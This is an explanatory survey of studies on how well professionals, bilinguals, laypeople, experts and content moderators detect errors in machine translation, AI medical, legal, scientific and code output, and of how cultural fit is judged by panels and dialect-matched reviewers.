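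Professional translators also miss errors when they see too little of the text. Läubli and colleagues showed them two English translations of Chinese text, one by a human and one by Microsoft's system, and asked which better conveyed the original. With isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. With whole articles, they chose the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. Some errors are easier to spot with more context. In one article, the machine called an event the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Anyone who reads both sentences can see that something is wrong, even without knowing Chinese.

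### Serious errors are mostly errors of meaning

MQM also records what kind of errors the professionals found. In the English-German data, 24.2% of accuracy errors were major, against 1.8% of fluency errors. In the Chinese-English data the figures were 69.3% and 10.5%. Combining these rates with how often each kind occurred, accuracy errors made up about 83% of all major errors in German and 77% in English, and fluency errors only 5% and 7%. (Terminology, style and the formatting of names and dates account for most of the rest.)

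The gap exists partly because MQM defines an error as major mainly when it changes the meaning, so an awkward sentence rarely qualifies, however much it annoys the reader. Reviewers also don't always need the source to catch accuracy errors, since Picinini and Castilho found that many can be spotted from context in travel reviews and help pages. Still, a reviewer who only polishes the language will spend most of their effort on errors that are minor under MQM.

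### The RATE study

The 2020 systems made many errors, but by 2024 the leading systems were good enough that judges had to look harder to find them. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) compared how three groups of people judged English-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition. They used 497 passages of news, fiction, social media posts and speech, each with one human translation and seven from the top-rated machine systems.

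One group was 13 professional translators who had degrees in translation or linguistics and had passed an editing test and an interview. The bilinguals were in-house evaluators who spoke Russian natively and had certified advanced English (level C1). They did not need a degree or translation experience. For the third group, the researchers reused the original WMT annotators' marks.

The professionals used a new scheme, RATE, which has fewer categories than MQM, five levels of severity instead of two, and separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and fluency. The bilinguals and the WMT annotators used a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which people highlight each error, label it major or minor, and give the segment one overall score. To compare the groups, the researchers counted RATE levels 4 and 5 as major and levels 2 and 3 as minor.

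| Per translated segment | Professional translators | In-house bilinguals | Original WMT annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes spent | 6.31 | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Errors marked | 4.66 | 3.34 | 0.65 |
| Major errors | 1.74 | 1.68 | 0.22 |
| Minor errors | 2.59 | 1.66 | 0.43 |

The professionals' total also includes 0.33 errors per segment at level 1, which covers negligible or debatable points.

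The WMT annotators differed most from the other groups. They spent about 34 seconds on each segment and marked a seventh as many errors as the professionals did. Their overall scores on this sample put seven of the eight translations in a single group with no statistically significant differences, while the bilinguals' scores separated the eight into six groups and the professionals' into seven. More time and stricter selection probably explain much of the gap between the bilinguals and the WMT annotators. The rating form can't explain much of it, because the bilinguals used almost the same procedure, with added examples of major and minor errors.

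Professional translators marked 1.32 more errors per segment than bilinguals did, but only 0.06 of those were major. The rest were minor or negligible. Taken at face value, this means that someone who only wants to stop serious errors in ordinary prose gains almost nothing by hiring a professional translator instead of a bilingual.

The near-tie may be misleading for two reasons. The groups used different scales, and bilinguals had to rate a middling error as either "major" or "minor". Professionals could rate it at level 3, which the researchers then counted as minor, and they used that rating 1.25 times per segment. If half of those errors would have been major on a two-level scale, the professionals' figure would rise from 1.74 to about 2.4 and the near-tie would disappear.

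Despite equal totals, the two groups often marked different errors. The bilinguals marked only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked, and the professionals marked 65% of those that the bilinguals marked. These figures overstate the overlap, because a segment in which one group marked nothing counts as a full match for the other. But bilinguals who checked the same segments agreed with one another only 59% of the time, about as often as bilinguals and professionals agreed. Much of the mismatch is therefore probably ordinary disagreement between careful readers.

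### Expertise, time or method?

The professionals in the RATE study knew more, worked more than twice as long and used a more detailed form. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would have had the same people use every scheme, which they could not afford.

A follow-up, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), removes one of these differences by having professional translators and bilinguals both use the RATE scheme, on 600 English-Russian translations chosen to be hard to judge. Because there is no list of the true errors, the researchers took two professionals' marks as the standard and counted how many of those errors another person also found. A third professional found 47% of the errors and 65% of the severe ones (levels 4 and 5), compared with 39% and 56% for a bilingual.

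When everyone used the same scale, the professionals had a larger advantage on severe errors than the first study suggests. This comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage, since professionals who were selected and trained the same way are likely to agree with each other about what counts as an error. Both figures are low, which is more surprising than the difference between them. One professional translator, who spent a median of 14 minutes on each segment, missed about a third of what another professional considered severe errors.

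Of the errors the bilinguals marked, 47% matched a professional's mark, compared with 44% for the third professional. The professionals therefore found more errors than the bilinguals but raised false alarms at about the same rate.

The share of errors that bilinguals found also depended on how the researchers presented the texts. The bilinguals who found 56% of the severe errors saw two translations of the same source. When bilinguals judged one translation at a time, they found 50%. This difference of about 6 percentage points has nothing to do with the reviewers' knowledge, yet it is more than half the gap between bilinguals and professionals.

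The follow-up also gives costs, so it is possible to work out what the extra detection is worth. One pass over 10,000 segments cost about $48,920 with professionals and $6,500 with bilinguals, or $4.24 more per segment. A professional typically marked about 1.1 severe errors per segment, so finding another 10% of them means roughly 0.11 more severe errors caught. That comes to about $39 for each extra one. This is cheap for a contract and expensive for a social media post. It would cost more per error in easier texts, which have fewer severe errors to find. (The best combination of language models in the study found more of the severe errors than either group, for about $1,720.)

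The bilinguals still spent less time, a median of 5 minutes per segment against the professionals' 14. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what extra time alone can do. Professional translators rechecked news translations they had already marked, using the same scheme. They deleted about 10% of their own marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese-English and 41% for English-German, for net increases of about 19% and 31%. In the RATE study, the professionals marked 40% more errors than the bilinguals. If bilinguals gain as much from a second look as these translators did, time could explain a large part of that difference.

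But a bilingual given nine more minutes might find nothing more to look at. Professionals may take longer because they know what to check, such as whether a term has an established Russian equivalent. Only an experiment that gave both groups the same time could settle this, and neither English-Russian study did that.

The extra marks may not all be real errors, because translators differ a great deal in strictness. In the 2020 Chinese-English data, the harshest of the six professionals gave 6.27 error points per segment and the mildest gave 3.50, although each had a similar mix of work. When translators in the re-marking experiment checked a colleague's marks instead of their own, they deleted 21% to 25% of them. Another professional would therefore probably reject some of the 4.66 errors per segment in the RATE study.

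Most of the extra marks are probably not noise, however. Riley and colleagues compared separate groups of translators and found that their marks agreed more closely after the second pass than before it. In one English-German comparison, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random quibbles should not have raised agreement. The test is imperfect because some translators trusted existing marks too readily. When the researchers planted false errors, the translators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese-English and 25% in English-German, and one translator left 79%.

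### Better than humans on accuracy, worse on fluency

In the RATE study, the professionals rated the leading machine translation systems above a human translator on accuracy but below on fluency. The human translator scored 80.8 out of 100 on accuracy, behind Dubformer (83.7) and Claude 3.5 (82.4), and 87.1 on fluency, ahead of Dubformer (84.1) and Claude 3.5 (78.8). This is nearly the reverse of how people often describe machine translation, as fluent but wrong in meaning.

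In the 2020 data, human translators led on both accuracy and fluency. In German, the machine translations had 3.3 times as many error points as the human ones for accuracy and 2.1 times as many for fluency, so they lagged most on accuracy. Much of the change since then is plausibly due to better systems, but it is hard to say how much because the two studies used different languages and scoring schemes. The systems in the RATE study are now two years old.

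Läubli and colleagues had earlier found a similar human lead in fluency. Professional translators who were asked which version was better English, without being asked about the meaning, preferred the human translation to Microsoft's machine translation for both single sentences and whole articles.

The accuracy result calls for more caution because it rests on one human translation of each text, and a different translator might have scored higher. Human translators may also lose accuracy points for deliberate choices. Freitag and colleagues found that additions were the only common type of error that humans made more often than machines in both language pairs, and suggested that translators sometimes add words to make a text read better. A judge who compares the translation closely with the source will mark such an addition as an error, even if the translator would defend it.

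Some evidence suggests that the split between accuracy and fluency goes beyond Russian. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of systems in five sets of WMT data from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of the pairs, one system was better on accuracy and the other on fluency. The more accurate system usually got the better overall MQM score, so anyone who looked only at that score would miss many of the differences in fluency. More recent data may not help much, because the 383 annotators in the 2026 WMT evaluation marked 561,481 errors as major or minor but did not record the type of each error, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

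"Fluent but wrong" therefore combines two claims. The first is that machines do worse on meaning than on style when compared with a human translator. That may no longer be true of the best systems in well-resourced languages, though the human advantage in style could matter a great deal in a novel. The second is that a smooth sentence can hide a serious error, and nothing in the RATE study casts doubt on that. Across all eight versions, the professionals marked 3.00 errors of form per segment and 1.56 errors of meaning, but the errors of meaning were more severe, averaging 3.9 out of 5 against 2.7. A good editor who knew only Russian could probably improve most of these translations, because awkward phrasing was the most common fault, but would have no reason to question a plausible mistranslation, such as a statement that a museum closes on Sundays.

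## Medical, legal, scientific and software output: what a layperson cannot see

Laypeople often have to decide whether to believe a medical, legal or scientific text without the knowledge to check it. They tend to judge it by what they can see, such as how confident it sounds, how long and well organised it is, and whether it agrees with common sense.

### Confidence, length and common sense

These cues work only slightly better than guessing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed US adults a question with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some participants saw exam questions in subjects most of them did not know, and others saw trivia. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants were more confident in the right one about 60% of the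 time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. In a second experiment, the same measure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers with no explanation. Participants lowered their confidence when the model wrote that it was not sure. This helps only if a model expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, which the default explanations in the first experiment evidently did too little.

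After seeing the model's answer, participants also answered the exam questions themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so laypeople who could change the model's answers would have made them slightly worse. The models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Overruling a better model would probably do more damage.

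Common sense also leads people to reject good advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults health advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of it was accurate but counterintuitive, such as managing chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants found this advice less credible than intuitive advice, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for a question about eggs and cholesterol. Whether the advice was intuitive affected its credibility about as much as its supposed source did, and sometimes more. Lay reviewers may therefore be most likely to doubt accurate advice when a patient's safety is at stake.

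### Lay trust in AI medical answers

The best-known study of lay trust in medical answers is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), published in NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Based on their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

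In the first experiment, 98 people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people who did not know the source judged the answers themselves:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
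| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Treating these as detection and false alarm rates gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, less than half that of the generalist in the earlier worked example.

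The low scores for doctors are less informative. The doctors' replies were often hastily typed, and one about taping fingers contains several misspellings. Participants found them harder to understand than the AI answers, although the two did not differ significantly in length or measured reading difficulty. Participants may simply have preferred cleaner prose. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor bluntly said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That answer is short, calm and suitably cautious, and gives a layperson no reason to object.

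However, an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" without being wrong, since three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" from the four physicians were enough to put it in that group. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that participants accepted may therefore have been acceptable.

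People did much better in a newer study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). Its 115 participants, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 pieces of chatbot advice about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 58% judged a piece of inaccurate advice to be inaccurate, and 14% wrongly judged a piece of accurate advice to be inaccurate, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The chatbot's tone made little difference, since people generally thought it sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

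The two results are compatible if laypeople catch errors that clash with something they already know. Most adults know something about heartburn and fever. The inaccurate advice may also have been cruder than a natural mistake, because an AI wrote it on request. Even so, 36% of participants accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision. The detection rate is only a rough guide, because the researchers decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check it.

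People do no better when they can question the AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and had to name relevant conditions and decide what to do. Some talked to one of three chatbots, and others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. After the conversation, participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the chatbots' suggestions. People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition.

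Part of the problem was that participants left out symptoms, so the chatbots often worked from incomplete information. But participants also had no way to recognise bad advice. When two of them described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newer chatbots may give fewer wrong suggestions than those in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), but that would not make users better at spotting the rest.

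### Scientific answers and the limits of searching

Laypeople often cannot check an answer to a difficult science question by looking it up. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write multiple-choice questions with four options. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after leaving out mistakes they recognised afterwards. People with similar training in a different field answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use anything on the web except AI assistants.

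The gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers paid question writers extra if outsiders failed. Answering a question also differs from checking a proposed answer, which gives the reviewer something to search for. Still, the outsiders were skilled, motivated and unhurried, and they scored only nine percentage points above guessing. They could find relevant pages but lacked the knowledge to tell which ones applied.

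The models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on the test's hardest 198 questions, and the leading models now have little room to improve on it. Someone outside the field who tried to correct such answers by searching the web would therefore probably introduce more errors than they fixed.

Specialists also miss errors, including some that take no specialist knowledge to spot. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers recruited at NASA to check an AI system's answers to questions about papers they had written. Each expert first commented freely and then went through a checklist of error patterns, which the team had developed by analysing 68 answers in an earlier phase of the study. The final version has 20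 patterns, such as a missed main point or an invented table number.

Without the checklist, all ten experts noticed that the system had misinterpreted a paper. Outsiders could not see many of these errors. One expert had asked how a crash-safety system helps in "nominal operation", and the answer treated a crash as part of normal operation. In the earlier phase, the system had read the "BVI" in "BVI noise", a sound that helicopter rotors make, as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction". It then built a consistent explanation on the wrong term.

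Only one of the ten experts noticed invented citation details without help, because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight did, according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. Yet anyone can check a citation. In the earlier phase, the system had referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 in a paper with four tables. A clerk would find these errors faster than an aeroacoustics engineer, who is concentrating on the acoustics.

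Some of the improvement may have come from looking a second time, because the checklist always came second. The system also used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that makes far more mistakes than current ones. The choice of model probably affects how often there are mistakes for experts to notice more than it affects what they notice.

A careful reader can catch other errors without expertise. One expert asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that bend light using fine patterns, and received an answer about what the components do. Nearly everything in the answer was true, but someone who had never heard of diffractive optics could see that it did not answer the question. The experts worried, however, that readers who did not know a paper would not know that the system had left out an important section of it.

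### Galen's drug recipes

A reviewer sometimes needs several kinds of expertise at once. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translated 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half came from a theoretical work with two published English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English.

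The reviewers of the AI translations had to know Ancient Greek and ancient medicine, including what Galen's minerals, plants and plasters were. They also had to recognise when the Greek text was doubtful, because the only usable edition of the recipe book dates from 1827 and contains errors. Since even specialists disagree about what some of the substances were, at least two experts marked every translation, without knowing which model had produced it. They then discussed their marks until they agreed on every error and its severity.

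They found 5 critical errors in the 30 translations of the theoretical work and 57 in the 30 translations of the recipes. The recipe errors were mostly wrong names for minerals, plants and drug properties, and many of the Greek words have a clear English equivalent that an expert would know. A reader of the English alone would see a list of exotic ingredients and have no reason to doubt any of them. (Zainaldin and colleagues did not test such readers, but it is hard to see what they could have gone on.)

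Automatic scores did not help much. On one recipe passage, the experts found 13 critical errors in ChatGPT's translation and scored it 0 out of 100. COMET, a standard program for rating translations, gave it 73%, just below its 76% average for the recipes.

A simple count of rare words was more useful. In the two worst passages, more than 40% of the distinct words were rare or missing in a large collection of Greek literature, while no other passage exceeded 24%. Anyone with the right software can run this check without knowing Greek and use it to decide which passages an expert should see first. The check can't show which word is wrong, and most of its apparent accuracy comes from those two passages. The correlation between rare words and quality in the recipes was −0.97 with them and −0.71 without them.

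### Taking a legal brief apart

A legal brief is a written argument to a court, and most of its claims rest on earlier cases. AI systems sometimes invent these cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions involving material fabricated by AI, which had passed 1,000 entries by the spring of 2026. This count omits fabrications that nobody noticed, and it can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound.

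*Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a California appeals court decided in September 2025, shows that a fake case is only the simplest kind of error. A lawyer used ChatGPT to improve drafts of his briefs and filed them without reading the results. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. A few of the cases did not exist, and many of the real ones had nothing to do with the points they were cited to support. The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It also refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the fabrications either.

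Checking a citation properly takes four steps:

1. Find the case, and confirm its name, court and year. Anyone can do this in a free online database.
2. Search the decision for the quotation. Anyone can do this too, and it would have exposed nearly all of the quotations in *Noland*.
3. Decide whether the case supports the claim. This usually takes a lawyer, because the quoted words may come from a dissenting judge, a passing remark or a court whose rulings don't apply.
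4. Check that the case is still good law. Commercial databases flag decisions that later courts have criticised or overruled, but a court may have rejected only one part of a decision, and a lawyer has to judge whether it is the part that matters.

Suppose a brief argues that a California warehouse does not have to pay its staff for time spent waiting for security checks, and cites *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk*. In that case, the US Supreme Court decided in 2014 that federal law does not require such pay, so a layperson who read the decision would probably approve the citation. But California has its own, stricter wage law, and in 2020 its supreme court ruled that Apple had to pay shop staff for time spent waiting for bag searches.

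Better tools make the first two steps less useful, but reviewers still need the others. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that draw their answers from real legal databases. The tools still gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, between 17% and 33% of the time. One answer about abortion law applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tests date from 2024, and newer versions may do better. But if tools stop inventing cases before they stop making other errors, a reviewer who only checks that cases exist will catch a shrinking share of the errors.

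### Code that passes its tests

Software is easier for a layperson to check than medical or legal text, because anyone can run it. Programmers also write tests, which are small programs that give the software a known input and check the result against the correct one. A guesthouse owner who can't program could try an AI-written booking page, run its tests and find that it charges for the wrong number of nights. But the owner would not discover that the page stores customers' passwords as readable text, because it works the same either way.

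METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with the judgement of experienced programmers. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. On 38% of the tasks, its code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept. When METR's staff reviewed the code, none of it was ready to add to the projects. The problems included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. METR estimated that getting the code that passed ready would take less than half an hour of work on average.

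For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of three projects to review AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

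Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to solve the problem, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were badly written, and a layperson may never see the harm because it falls on whoever has to change the code a year later. The result may understate how well the agents would do in practice, because they couldn't revise their work after feedback as a human contributor would. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones write better code. Passing tests would still be weak evidence that their code is easy to maintain.

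### Inattention and lack of knowledge

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the knowledge to spot them. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowd workers to compare short AI-written hotel highlights with the hotel descriptions behind them and mark any errors. Two of the ten pairs each worker saw were attention checks with obvious errors. One highlight, for a hotel in Dubai, mentioned views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks, although all were native English speakers with good approval ratings and could earn a bonus of more than half their basic pay.

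A reviewer can see that the Hudson is not in Dubai, or at least that the description doesn't mention it, without knowing about hotels. But the workers also marked many things that were not errors. Specialists at the travel company Trivago examined 60 of the marks and found no error in 32. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the text.

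The 24% figure does not describe crowd workers in general. In an earlier set of hotel highlights, people only had to say whether a highlight contained an error and what kind, and the check was a single obvious fault. Between 63% and 73% of the judgements on each highlight came from people who had passed that check. The task behind the 24% figure was harder because people had to mark the exact words, and they had to pass two checks. These differences may explain much of the gap.

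Inattention and ignorance need different remedies. Shorter texts, fewer items and a checklist can help a careless reviewer, but they won't help a careful reviewer who lacks the expertise to notice that a translation of Galen names the wrong plant. Planting an obvious error and a specialist one can show which problem a reviewer has. A reviewer who misses a claim that the Hudson River is in Dubai isn't reading closely enough, while one who catches it but accepts an overruled case as good law needs legal knowledge or a lawyer's help.

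The table separates the checks for each type of content. Those in the middle column still need time and access to the source.

| Content type | Checks open to anyone | Checks that need an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Does the text answer the patient's question? Do the doses match those in the doctor's order? Do the cited sources exist? | Is the advice right for this patient? Is a warning sign missing? Is advice that sounds odd actually correct? |
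| Scientific answers | Do the references, page numbers and tables exist? Does the answer contradict itself? | Is the explanation right? Does it reflect the paper's main finding? Is an important section missing? |
| Translations of technical texts | Do the numbers match? Which passages contain many rare words? | Does each term name the right substance or process? Is the source text itself faulty? |
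| Legal briefs | Does each case exist? Does each quotation appear in it? | Does the case support the claim? Does it apply in this court? Is it still good law? |
| Software | Does the program run, pass its tests and do what the user asked? | Do the tests cover what matters? Is the code secure? Can other programmers maintain it? |
| Summaries of everyday texts | Does the source support every claim? Is an important point missing? | Usually none, unless the source is specialist |

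## Cultural fit and literary style: when the judge must know the audience

The standard for cultural fit is how the audience responds, so the way to check a judgement about it is to ask the audience. A lawyer can read later decisions to check whether a case is still good law, but nobody can look up whether a joke will make people laugh, or whether a German bank will annoy its customers by calling them *du*, the informal word for "you".

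People can therefore disagree about cultural fit without any of them being wrong. Two German customers can disagree about being addressed as *du* and both be right about their own reactions, whereas if two pharmacists disagree about the maximum dose of a drug, at least one of them is wrong.

A credential is also weaker evidence of cultural knowledge than of technical knowledge. A licensed pharmacist has been tested on doses, but someone with a degree in German may not know how retired people in Saxony like a bank to address them. Being a native speaker helps, but native speakers know some parts of an audience better than others, and those who moved abroad 20 years ago may be out of date.

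Some questions about culture have right answers. One knowledgeable person can confirm the date of a festival or the correct form of a Korean verb, and a second opinion adds little.

### Why a panel is better than one expert

In an invented example, a German savings bank uses an AI system to write messages in its app, and the system addresses everybody with the informal *du*. When the bank shows some messages to ten customers, six like the tone and four find it disrespectful. A single reviewer would have given the bank only one of these views, and a majority vote would have hidden the four customers' objection.

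The 6-4 split is itself the finding, because it means the bank has a choice to make. If all four objectors are over 60, the bank can write to older customers differently. If they have nothing obvious in common, it can let customers choose how they are addressed, or reword the messages to avoid "you" altogether.

The bank may even choose the form the minority prefers. Suppose an unwanted *du* annoys a customer three times as much as an unwanted *Sie*, the formal word. If six of every ten customers prefer *du* and four prefer *Sie*, then using *du* causes 12 units of annoyance (4 × 3) and using *Sie* causes 6 (6 × 1), so *Sie* is the better choice.

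Ten people are too few to measure the split precisely. Even if the bank picked them at random, the share of all customers who object could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The bank can't tell which group is larger, but it can rule out that almost nobody objects.

A panel is also more likely to include somebody with an unusual objection. If a phrase would offend one customer in ten, a panel of ten randomly chosen customers has a 65% chance of including someone it offends, compared with 10% for a single reader. Extra proofreaders didn't help with the wrong paracetamol interval because none of them could recognize the error. Extra readers help here because they react differently from one another, but only if they are as varied as the audience. Ten young employees of the bank could all miss what bothers its older customers.

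### Culturally dependent questions and raters' backgrounds

Not every output needs a panel, so it helps to know which ones depend on culture. Developers often test AI models in other languages by translating MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions and mark those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

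Global MMLU reports that annotators marked 28% of the MMLU questions they reviewed as requiring cultural knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Even a flawless translation into Yoruba doesn't correct this skew, because a translated question about US law still tests knowledge of US law. Model rankings also changed more on the culturally dependent questions than on the others, so a single overall score can hide which model does best on questions about a given culture.

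An organisation could sort its own outputs in the same way and send only the culturally dependent ones to people who know the audience. But all the questions in *Global MMLU* have an answer key. They test what somebody knows about a culture, which is closer to domain knowledge than to judging how its members will respond.

The *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from large, varied groups of people. More than 100 people in the US rated each of 350 conversations, and smaller groups in the US and India rated another 990. The dataset keeps every rating along with the rater's background, so researchers can see who disagreed instead of getting one "safe" or "unsafe" label. Later analyses found that some demographic groups rated the same conversations differently.

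*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Which models ranked highest depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. But a person's background only roughly predicts their opinion, because people of the same age and nationality also disagree.

A panel can judge only the drafts it sees. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If an organisation shows its panel three similar drafts from one model, the members may agree only because they had no real choice.

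Sarcasm allows a stricter test of cultural knowledge because readers' labels can be checked against what the writer meant. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) asked Arabic speakers to label texts whose writers had already recorded their own dialect and whether they were being sarcastic. The annotators were more accurate with texts in their own dialect, and Abu Farha and Magdy recommend recruiting native speakers of the dialect.

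*Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) found that annotators were more lenient about possible hate speech in their own dialect. They may have recognised harmless banter that outsiders took for abuse, or become accustomed to abuse that outsiders found shocking. Unlike the sarcasm study, this one can't show which group was right.

### Moderators outside their own dialect

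Social media companies often have people judge posts in dialects they don't speak. These moderators mostly check human writing, but the job resembles reviewing AI output, and they receive the posts that automated filters can't classify confidently. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, studied how companies moderate content in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

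Companies treated Arabic as one language, so a Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, where the dialects and customs are very different. Moderators took a dialect test after training, but Elswah and colleagues heard that it was easy to pass. In their CDT report, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), one moderator blames most of the team's mistakes on not understanding the language.

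In East Africa, the firms that moderate Kiswahili for the large platforms hired almost only Kenyans. When a Tanzanian post puzzled them, moderators guessed or asked a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. One former moderator told CDT (2024) that the analyst might tell them to decide and discuss it later in training, but that they lost marks if the decision was wrong. The second check did little to help with Tanzanian slang because the analyst had the same gap in knowledge.

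Quechua is a family of languages, and some of its varieties are very different from each other, yet some companies expected a few moderators to handle all of them. One company also machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish before review. In the Tamil study, moderators received posts machine-translated into English and weren't told the original language. A moderator who sees only such a translation can't recognise a regional insult from the wording, however well they know the region.

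Sometimes the moderators understood a post but had no rule that covered it. Former Quechua moderators said they left harmful posts up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the posts broke no written policy. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the US-based policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Somebody who knew the audience had to help write the policy, since hiring more Tamil speakers to apply the same one would not have solved the problem.

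These failures removed harmless posts and also left harmful ones online. Some users wrote in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same words in Spanish. Thakur (2026) found that Quechua women with a following on TikTok and YouTube faced abuse because of their race, gender and language, and that the platforms' moderation and reporting systems did not protect them.

Local rules help only if moderators can apply them. TikTok allowed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from Tunisia but removed it if it came from the Gulf. It allowed videos about khat, a leaf people chew as a stimulant, from Kenya but removed those from Tanzania. Moderators said they often forgot which rule applied where. Many also had to review 700 to 1,000 posts a day, and 1,000 posts in an eight-hour shift leaves less than 30 seconds for each.

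JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, uses reviewers from each country, so Rwandans review posts from Rwanda. Digital rights activists praised the results. But the platform has only about three million users, and CDT did not measure its error rate.

None of these studies measured how often moderators were wrong, because they rely on surveys and interviews. The Arabic study interviewed six moderators, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*, the Tamil study combined 17 interviews with a survey of 147 users. Tired and badly paid moderators would also make mistakes in their own dialects. The sarcasm experiment is better evidence that dialect affects accuracy, while the interviews explain how companies end up with the wrong reviewers.

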